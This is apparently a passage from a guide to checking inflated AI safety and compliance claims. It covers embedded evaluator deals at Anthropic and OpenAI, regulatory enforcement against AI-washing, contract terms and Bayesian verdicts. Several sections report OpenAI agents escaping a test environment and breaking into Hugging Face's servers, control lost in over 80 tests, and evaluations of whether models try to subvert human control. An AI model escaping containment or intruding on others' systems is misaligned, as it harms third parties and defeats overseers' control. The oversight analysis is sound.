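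Anthropic also influenced what METR looked at. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving capabilities and safety partway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion. What the check would have found is unknown. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes, so it relied on the company's records and its staff's explanations.

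This differs from a pilot that METR ran earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything further that was important to METR's conclusions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

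On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and how disputes are settled.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish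 results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

That last restriction is serious because some of the worst problems may arise before release. In one incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents like this one, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Under Transluce's terms, if a flaw appeared only in an internal model, the public could learn of it only through OpenAI.

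Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the managers whose work it assessed will see what the public cannot. METR described no such arrangement for its work at Anthropic. The committee is still part of the organisation making the claims, so it can't replace a backcheck by an outsider.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that places six staff inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether OpenAI could detect reasoning about such subversion. Under further terms from Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how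 any redactions affect its conclusions.

Goodfire's role is less like an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the heading "independent assessors" still doesn't show what each of the four names under it is there to do.

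Mowshowitz also argues that the agreements fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not at a comparable level. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House accord on working with external evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

### How the arrangements compare

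| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | Reports go to the plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Colleges repeat 20% of readings | The same |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders, with free model use from Anthropic | No announced backchecks | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
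| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce's own funders, with computing from OpenAI | A board committee sees the full findings | Transluce, subject to redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

The two AI arrangements have removed the fee, the most obvious problem in the old Gujarat system. But the company under assessment still decides whether the assessor comes back, as in Gujarat, where this also made auditors lenient. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

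### Proposals for graded audits

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a week with a public model to a year inside the company, so several proposals would divide audits into levels. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. It breaks the design of a review into six questions, including who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees and what the public learns, and offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each. A company could then choose a comprehensive option on access and a minimalist one on disclosure, which is roughly the combination in METR's November assessment.

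In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

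None of the current arrangements comes near the top of that scale. METR worked from records that Anthropic supplied, and Transluce will see a selection of evaluations. Both are reasonable ways to catch honest mistakes and overconfident summaries, but a company that wanted to hide something could leave it out of the material it provides.

Audit levels would help a buyer compare two claims if the level appears beside the conclusion and nobody sells a first-level audit as proof of safety. They could also become just another badge that companies display, as SOC 2 reports often have.

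Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds the assessment around specific safety claims. The developer states a claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it and reports the result publicly. One claim in the OpenAI pilot, according to Mowshowitz, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This approach suits coverage claims well because it leaves less room for an impressive assessment of something irrelevant. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo is an evaluator and would itself benefit from wider access, but its warning matches the Gujarat result, where plants polluted less under a regulator that could punish them.

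### Access against independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic announced its terms, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Gyges traces this money to a foundation whose main funders invest in Anthropic.

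The funding concern is fairly weak, because a grant that passes through two organisations gives Anthropic little control. The team's small size is a real problem, but two and a half people were enough to find the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97. The social ties matter more because they may soften a judgement without anyone noticing. Redactions also leave readers relying on METR's judgement. One member of the November assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That is good practice, but an accounting firm's rules might have kept the person off the team.

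METR's published record counts in its favour. It called the February report's evidence inadequate, criticised the wording of the August report and said openly that the redactions were a problem. A captured checker would be unlikely to do all three. But METR also agreed each time that the risk was low. An honest checker would report that if the risk is low, and a slightly lenient one would report it if the risk is moderate, so the record alone can't show which kind of checker METR is.

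The right balance between access and independence depends on the claim. If anyone can install the product and attack it, as with Microsoft's toolkit, special access adds little, so the buyer should choose the checker with the fewest ties to the company. If the evidence exists only in the company's records, as with the speed of Anthropic's research, a fully independent outsider will learn almost nothing, so a checker with closer ties and published terms is the better choice. Many claims contain both kinds of statement, and it makes sense to split these between two checkers. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can sometimes provide both access and independence.

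### What insiders can add

Employees often know things that no document records, so a checker who interviews them may learn where a claim is weak. The value of these interviews depends on whether staff feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different reasons for the dismissals.

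*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not given a more specific account in public.

The researchers deny mishandling information and accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny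 Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the letter went to OpenAI's safety bodies and said that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

An outsider can't decide between these accounts without the messages at issue, which neither side has published. Companies have legitimate rules about confidential material, and an employee can break one while trying to help an evaluator. Whichever account is correct, a dismissal over contact with an outside evaluator sends an unusually clear signal to everyone else who might be interviewed. OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later.

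The terms for Apollo also make interviews harder to use. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from claims by a confused or resentful employee, but it also gives OpenAI influence over which testimony Apollo can publish.

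A checker should treat what an insider says as a lead and look for the record behind it. An employee who mentions that a filter was off can often name the system and the dates, so the checker can request the relevant log. Sincere insiders can still be wrong about the overall picture. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a person can work much faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

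The same caution applies to people with a grievance, such as the anonymous customer who wrote about Delve. Before choosing an outside evaluator, a buyer can ask whether the evaluator's staff may talk to the company's employees without a manager present, and what happens to an employee who tells them something the company wanted kept private.

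## Using disclosure law and enforcement

An outside evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show, but a regulator can demand documents, and a court can make a company pay for a false statement. Few buyers will sue over a coverage claim, but the legal standards still help them see which statements a company should be able to back up.

### What makes an inflated claim unlawful

The broadest American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

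The company must also have a reasonable basis for a claim when it makes the claim, which is called substantiation. A company that guesses and turns out to be right has still broken this rule. If an advertisement says "tests show", the company must have those tests. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. If reasonable buyers understand "covered" to mean that a control works, the invented vendor that advertised 95% coverage needs evidence of working controls for 95 requirements, but it has a passed test on the current version for only 36. A phrase such as "we take safety seriously" is much harder to challenge because it contains no fact to substantiate.

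The SEC's Rule 10b-5, which protects investors, bars a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact or leaving out a material fact needed to keep its other statements from misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Claims under this rule require proof that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, though carelessness is enough under some other provisions the SEC can use. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the rule but a half-truth can. A developer that publishes its eight best test results and withholds the two worst therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that publishes nothing.

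States have their own consumer protection laws, usually with a similar test for deception, and their attorneys general can sue under them. Some of these laws also protect businesses as buyers, while others cover only personal purchases.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to a rule about AI safety claims. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. This would cover a statement like OpenAI's about Astra's safeguards. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

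Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a single penalty is unlikely to outweigh the gain from an inflated claim. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It applies only to companies that train very large models, so it doesn't cover a compliance vendor's claim of "ten out of ten".

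The EU AI Act penalises misleading information mainly when a company gives it to the authorities. Under Article 99, which has applied since August 2025, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or a certification body can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for giving it misleading information. Neither fine applies to false claims on a sales page, which fall under older EU advertising rules. Those rules forbid companies from telling consumers that they have signed a code of conduct when they haven't, and from displaying a quality mark without permission.

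### Advertised figures against the evidence

The cases below come from the published complaints, orders and announcements of the FTC, the SEC and the Texas attorney general. All six companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company | What it advertised | What the regulator alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | A detector of AI-written text that was 98% accurate | 53% accuracy on general text in independent tests | Must hold evidence for accuracy claims |
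| accessiBe (FTC, 2025) | An AI tool that makes any website meet the accessibility guidelines | Menus, headings, tables and images still failed | $1 million |
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Scanners that detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | A school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision (FTC, 2024) | Face recognition trained on millions of faces, without gender or racial bias | Training images of about 100,000 people, and error rates that varied between groups | Must hold evidence for such claims |
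| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Medical summaries with fewer than one severe invented statement per 100,000 | The figures were probably inaccurate | Five-year agreement, no payment |
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | AI that learned from clients' data to choose investments | It lacked the capabilities it claimed | $225,000 |

Workado's claim of 98% accuracy may have been true for some texts. The FTC said the company had trained its detector on academic writing but sold it for writing of all kinds. The tool only classified text as written by a person or a machine, so 53% accuracy was little better than chance.

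The accessiBe case is the closest to a coverage claim, because the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines are a published list of requirements and the company claimed that its tool met them automatically. Absolute claims like this one and Evolv's "all weapons" are easy to refute, because one counterexample is enough, such as a menu that fails the guidelines. After the stabbing, the school made its scanners more sensitive, and according to the FTC about half of the alarms were then false.

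Pieces claimed a severe error rate below one in 100,000, which takes more evidence to support than most vendors will have. Showing such a rate takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, and a reader must also know what counts as "severe". The company's agreement with Texas requires it to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures, or have an independent auditor assess them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the state's announcement misrepresented the agreement.

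In March 2024 the SEC announced its first AI-washing cases, the Delphia case and one against Global Predictions. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and paid $175,000. Like most of the others, these two concern what the AI could do. None of the six concerns a claim about an AI safety framework. The False Claims Act settlement with MORSECORP over its security score of 104 is closer to that kind of claim.

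### Claims made to other businesses

The FTC protects business buyers as well as households from deceptive AI claims. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI-washing cases since 2024, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The same standards of deception and substantiation apply when the purchaser is a professional (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*).

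In the most recent case DLA Piper counted, from May 2026, the FTC alleged that three marketing companies told small businesses that an AI tool listened to conversations through smart devices and used what it heard to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the companies used no such tool and were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. They agreed to pay a combined $930,000.

The settlement mattered in that case because the FTC would otherwise have had to win an administrative order and then sue in federal court to get money back. This is why so many of the cases end with a promise not to repeat the conduct. A company that breaks an order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, so a second false claim may cost it far more than the first.

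Growth Cave advertised software that would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course. The FTC said users still had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). The alert also quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that AI companies' claims are "not infrequently" "wildly inaccurate". He mostly sees companies that somebody already suspects, as the European Commission's legal experts did, so his remark isn't an estimate for the whole market.

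In December 2025 the FTC also set aside one of its AI orders, a settlement with Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. In the original complaint, the agency treated supplying the tool as unlawful because users could post false reviews with it. In the new order, it called that theory too broad. The case wasn't about an inflated claim Rytr made about its own product, so the decision doesn't help a vendor with an unsupported accuracy figure.

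The Commission said it could still properly act against companies that give sellers deceptive marketing material, and it used that theory against two of the three marketing companies in May. A vendor that gives its resellers a slide reading "all ten risks covered" could be liable in the same way.

### The suits over OpenAI's safety statements

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of hurting children and of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

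Arkansas says OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm and given bad medical advice, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The state wants $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 where the victim was older or disabled. It also asks the court to bar tests of OpenAI's most capable models until independent monitors have verified the safeguards. If the court agreed, the monitors would have a right of access that OpenAI couldn't withdraw.

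OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for children and that it is still improving them. It also said that its review of other incidents had found nothing close to the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. If so, that would weaken the case for an order about the current product more than the case for penalties over past statements. The states will also have to show what reasonable users took "safe" to mean, since the word is broad.

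Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, depends on more specific statements. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure research environments. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the July attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging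 Face told it about the attack. The state says this makes the assurances misleading.

The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is hard to interpret because it comes without the total number of tests or a definition of "lost control" that would separate a trivial lapse from an attack on another company.

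*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The company also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general, but the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Whether other laboratories have the same problem doesn't bear on whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate, though it may affect what remedy is fair.

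The caption of California's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as unfair competition. This case and the eight states' suits may show how courts judge a frontier developer's assurances about its testing. No ruling on the merits had been reported in any of them by late November.

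The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the demands covered marketing materials as well as safety incidents, so the FTC may be comparing what the companies promised with what happened. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and many end without a case.

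### What greenwashing enforcers have done

Regulators of green investment funds have more experience with coverage claims. In 2024 the SEC fined Invesco $17.5 million for saying that 70% to 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated". Invesco had no written policy defining ESG integration, and its percentages included a large amount of money in index-tracking funds that took no account of environmental or social factors. A vendor that counts mapped requirements as covered is doing much the same thing.

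DWS, the asset manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, reported €459 billion in ESG-integrated assets for 2020. A year later, after tightening its definition, it reported €115 billion in ESG assets. Its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, said publicly in 2021 that the company overstated its ESG work. The SEC fined DWS's American arm $19 million in 2023, and Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in April 2025, more than three and a half years after Fixler spoke out.

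Australia's securities regulator has won three penalties in court:

- Mercer, a pension fund, paid A$11.3 million. Its "Sustainable Plus" options promised to exclude fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling but held shares in 49 companies from those industries.
- Vanguard paid A$12.9 million over a bond fund that it described as ethically screened. About 74% of the fund's securities by value had no screening against the ethical criteria. Vanguard had found the problem and reported it itself.
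- Active Super, another pension fund, paid A$10.5 million for investing in areas such as gambling and coal after saying it had ruled them out.

These cases were relatively easy to prove because a fund's holdings are on record, and anyone can compare them with what the fund promised. Most AI claims have no such record. The nearest equivalent is a saved set of test results for a named version of the system, which is one more reason to ask for those results before buying.

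The EU consumer rules that took effect on 27 September 2026 ban several common greenwashing techniques. A company may not use a general term such as "eco-friendly" without recognised excellent performance, or make a claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part. Sustainability labels must be based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority. Claims about future performance need a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly.

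These rules apply only to environmental and certain social claims made to consumers. If they also applied to AI safety, claiming to be "aligned with leading frameworks" would probably be illegal, and a company couldn't award itself a compliance badge.

### Who finds the misstatements

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and recorded who brought each one to light. Employees accounted for 17%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where the False Claims Act lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In a later study, the same researchers estimated that only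 about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

These were mainly financial frauds, and an employee can recognise a false invoice more easily than an overstated safety control. But the pattern fits the AI and security cases so far. A former MORSECORP employee received about $851,000 of the company's $4.6 million settlement, and the case against DWS began with allegations from its own head of sustainability. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage safety risks at frontier developers if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but it doesn't give them a share of any penalty.

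Akyildirim and colleagues studied ESG incidents that the data company RepRisk had collected from media and outside groups, including campaign groups, so their figures can't show how many misstatements employees or regulators found first. They compared companies before and after a reporting mandate with companies not yet subject to one, across 99,661 company-years. Government mandates raised the number of detected incidents, but stock exchange mandates did not have the same effect.

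The media also flagged more claims by companies that were already publishing reports before the mandate, which suggests that a standard format helps outsiders compare companies. The increase also appeared in subjects the mandate didn't cover, so a rule about emissions, for example, would also be followed by more flagged claims about social matters. Akyildirim and colleagues attribute this to closer overall scrutiny. But a media flag is an accusation, and some of the additional ones could be mistaken.

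The effect of enforcement on other companies may depend on publicity. Matthew Johnson studied a policy under which the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about penalties above a set amount. He compared areas where a penalty fell just above the cut-off with areas where it fell just below. Nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations after a press release, and he estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. The study measured safety violations rather than disclosure, but it suggests that a small regulator gains a lot by publishing its cases in detail.

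### Whether liability makes companies say less

Critics of enforcement argue that companies will respond by disclosing less, which in environmental policy is called greenhushing. The consultancy South Pole reported in 2022 that almost a quarter of the companies it surveyed had set a science-based climate target and did not plan to publicise it beyond the minimum. The survey can't show that fear of lawsuits was the reason, and South Pole, which sells climate services, benefits when companies advertise their efforts.

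Better evidence comes from securities lawsuits. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk compared what companies told investors before and after 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies provided less information after they were sued. They may have had other reasons to say less, such as bad results, but the finding is evidence against the idea that lawsuits make companies more open.

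In AI, there is a particular risk that enforcement will discourage companies from tracking their own incidents. California has used OpenAI's own admission of more than 80 incidents against it, and a rival's lawyers may conclude that it is better not to count theirs. The rule that punishes half-truths but not silence also gives companies a reason to stay silent.

Lawmakers can require disclosure so that companies can't stay silent. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

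Mandatory disclosure can also change what companies do. When a US law required mining companies to include safety violations in their financial reports, citations at their mines fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, according to Hans Christensen and colleagues. The violations were already public on a government website, so the improvement came from putting them where investors would see them.

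Mandatory disclosure covers only what the mandate lists. It doesn't apply to the makers of compliance tools, and a company can comply with careful wording that commits it to little. A mandate therefore does more to reveal whether a company has a safety framework than how well the framework works.

The harm from greenhushing also depends on which claims disappear. The substantiation rule requires only a reasonable basis, so a vendor that has tested 36 of 120 requirements can safely say so. If it withdraws a claim of "95% covered", buyers lose only a misleading number. They lose more when a careful company stops publishing honest, unflattering results. Buyers can limit that loss by asking for the results privately, under a contract.

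### Documenting a claim and complaining about it

A complaint is much stronger if the buyer can show exactly what the company said and when. The file should contain:

- a dated copy of the page, slide or email, with its address and the name of anyone who repeated the claim in a meeting;
- the product version and settings on offer at the time;
- a note of why the claim mattered to the purchase, since this goes to whether it was material;
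- the letter asking for evidence, and the reply or the lack of one;
- records of any test, including the failures the buyer couldn't reproduce.

The buyer should write to the vendor before filing a complaint. If the claim was an honest mistake, the vendor will often correct it. A vendor that keeps advertising a figure after learning it is wrong is in a much weaker position, as MORSECORP was after it delayed correcting its score.

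| Who made the claim, and to whom | Where to complain |
|---|---|
| A vendor, to American consumers or businesses | The FTC and the state attorney general |
| A listed company or investment adviser, to investors | The SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million |
| A contractor, to the US government | The Department of Justice, or a False Claims Act suit through a lawyer |
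| A frontier developer, about catastrophic risk | The California attorney general |
| An AI provider, about its duties under the EU AI Act | The national market surveillance authority |
| An auditor, in a SOC 2 report | The state accountancy board and the AICPA |

The FTC doesn't settle individual disputes, but it adds complaints to a database that other agencies can search, and several complaints about one vendor may lead to a case. State offices sometimes act faster. The Arizona Attorney General's Office, which has a consumer complaint form on its website, announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of deceiving Arizonans in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. New York's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

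A competitor can also challenge national advertising before the National Advertising Division, an industry body. Fleischaker notes that its decisions are not legally binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read them. Researchers who aren't buying the product can use most of these routes too, though publishing the evidence may achieve more.

### Contract terms that help

Most buyers will get further with a contract than with a regulator. Many business contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which only the written terms count. The salesperson's "fully compliant" then has little or no force unless the buyer gets it into the contract. A usable clause for the vendor with 120 requirements might read:

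> By 1 December 2026, version 4.2 in its default settings had passed a test for 36 of the 120 requirements in the 2025 edition of the framework. The supplier will provide the record of any of these tests within ten working days of a request, and will tell the buyer within ten working days if the number falls. If the statement was false when made, the buyer may end the contract and recover the fees it has paid.

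The first sentence specifies the edition, version, evidence level and date, so both sides would agree on what counts as false. The duty to report a fall covers updates. The right to leave is modeled on the remedy the FTC obtained for Evolv's school customers, and is more useful to most buyers than a claim for damages, which requires proof of loss. A lawyer should adapt the wording to local law.

The buyer should also check for terms that undermine the promise. A liability cap can reduce the refund to a month's fees unless the contract exempts the refund from the cap. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, which would stop a buyer from warning others. If a vendor advertises that it meets 95 requirements but will guarantee only 36, the buyer has already learned a more accurate figure than the advertised one.

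## Stating the verdict

By this stage a checker usually has several pieces of evidence of unequal strength, but a buyer wants one answer. The checker has to combine the evidence into a probability that the claim is inflated, then decide how to word the verdict.

### Combining the evidence

In the running example, a document screen flagged the vendor, which left a 47% chance that its claim was inflated. The checker then drew ten of the 100 requirements the vendor kept in scope, and three failed. A likelihood ratio shows how much each result should count. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is inflated, divided by its probability if the claim is honest:

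odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the number of inflated claims for each honest one. In this example, an honest vendor lacks controls for five of the 100 requirements, as it advertised, and a vendor with an inflated claim lacks controls for 40.

| Evidence | Probability if inflated | Probability if honest | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance the claim is inflated |
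|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| The screen flags the vendor | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.89 | 47% |
| Exactly three of ten draws fail | 22% | 0.64% | 34.5 | 30.7 | 97% |

A checker who accused every flagged vendor with three *or more* failures would be right about 99% of the time. Of the 170 flagged claims in the earlier example, this rule would catch about 68 of the 80 inflated ones and, on average, wrongly accuse fewer than one of the 90 honest ones. For vendors with exactly three failures, an accusation would be right 97% of the time, because their cases are the weakest in the group.

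Both figures depend on the assumptions. Three failures would give 88% if a vendor that inflated its claims typically lacked ten controls instead of 40, or 85% if only 2% of vendors inflated their claims.

The calculation also doesn't show how inflated the claim is. Three failures in ten draws are consistent with a true total of about 8 to 63 failures in 100. The checker can therefore reject the vendor's figure of five, but shouldn't state that the vendor covers 70%.

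### When the two results overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the screen and sample results are independent among honest vendors and among inflated ones. Poor record-keeping can violate this condition. An honest vendor with messy documents might trigger the screen and fail the sample because the inspector can't find the records of controls that work.

Suppose one in five of the flagged honest vendors is like this, and shows three failures as often as an inflated vendor does. The probability of three failures from a flagged honest vendor rises from 0.64% to 4.9%:

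0.8 × 0.64% + 0.2 × 22% ≈ 4.9%

The likelihood ratio falls to about 4.5, and the chance that the claim is inflated falls from 97% to 80%. If the inspector judged the ten requirements only from the pages the screen had already covered, the sample might add nothing, and the chance would stay at 47%. The checker can reduce the overlap by testing the controls themselves instead of reading about them, and by giving the job to someone who hasn't seen the screen's result.

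### Four verdicts

Few readers will want a probability, so the checker also needs a short scale:

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Evidence at the level the wording implies, and a sample large enough to expose a false claim | 39 random draws from the 100 requirements, with no failures |
| Supported in a narrower form | The same evidence, but only for part of the claim | "36 of 120 requirements passed a test on version 4.2" |
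| Unsupported | The claimant has not produced adequate evidence, and the checker has found none against the claim | The vendor refuses to share records, and nobody outside can run a test |
| Contradicted | A counterexample to an absolute claim, or failures that would be very unlikely if the claim were true | Three failures in ten draws |

The checker can give one claim two verdicts. For example, the evidence may contradict "95% covered" but support "36 of 120 tested", if the records of the 36 tests prove reliable.

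"Unsupported" doesn't mean false, and checkers disagree about what to infer when a company refuses access to evidence. Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification. Under the accountants' standard described below, a practitioner who lacks evidence qualifies the conclusion, declines to give one, or withdraws. For a coverage claim, "unsupported" is the safer verdict, because a vendor may refuse for an ordinary reason such as a confidentiality agreement. The checker should publish the refusal and the reason for it with the verdict.

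### Inflated and dishonest claims

None of these verdicts is about honesty, and the 97% is only the probability that the claim is inflated, intentionally or not. To call a claim dishonest, the checker needs evidence of what the claimant knew when it made the claim, such as an internal report with the lower figure or a delay like MORSECORP's in correcting its score.

A pattern of choices can raise suspicion of bias without proving intent. Auditors have to consider whether a company's judgements show bias even if each one is reasonable by itself. If a vendor made 20 close decisions about what to exclude and all 20 raised its figure, the checker can report the pattern and ask for an explanation. The checker should avoid words such as "fake" and "lied", which would need further proof.

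### Limited and reasonable assurance

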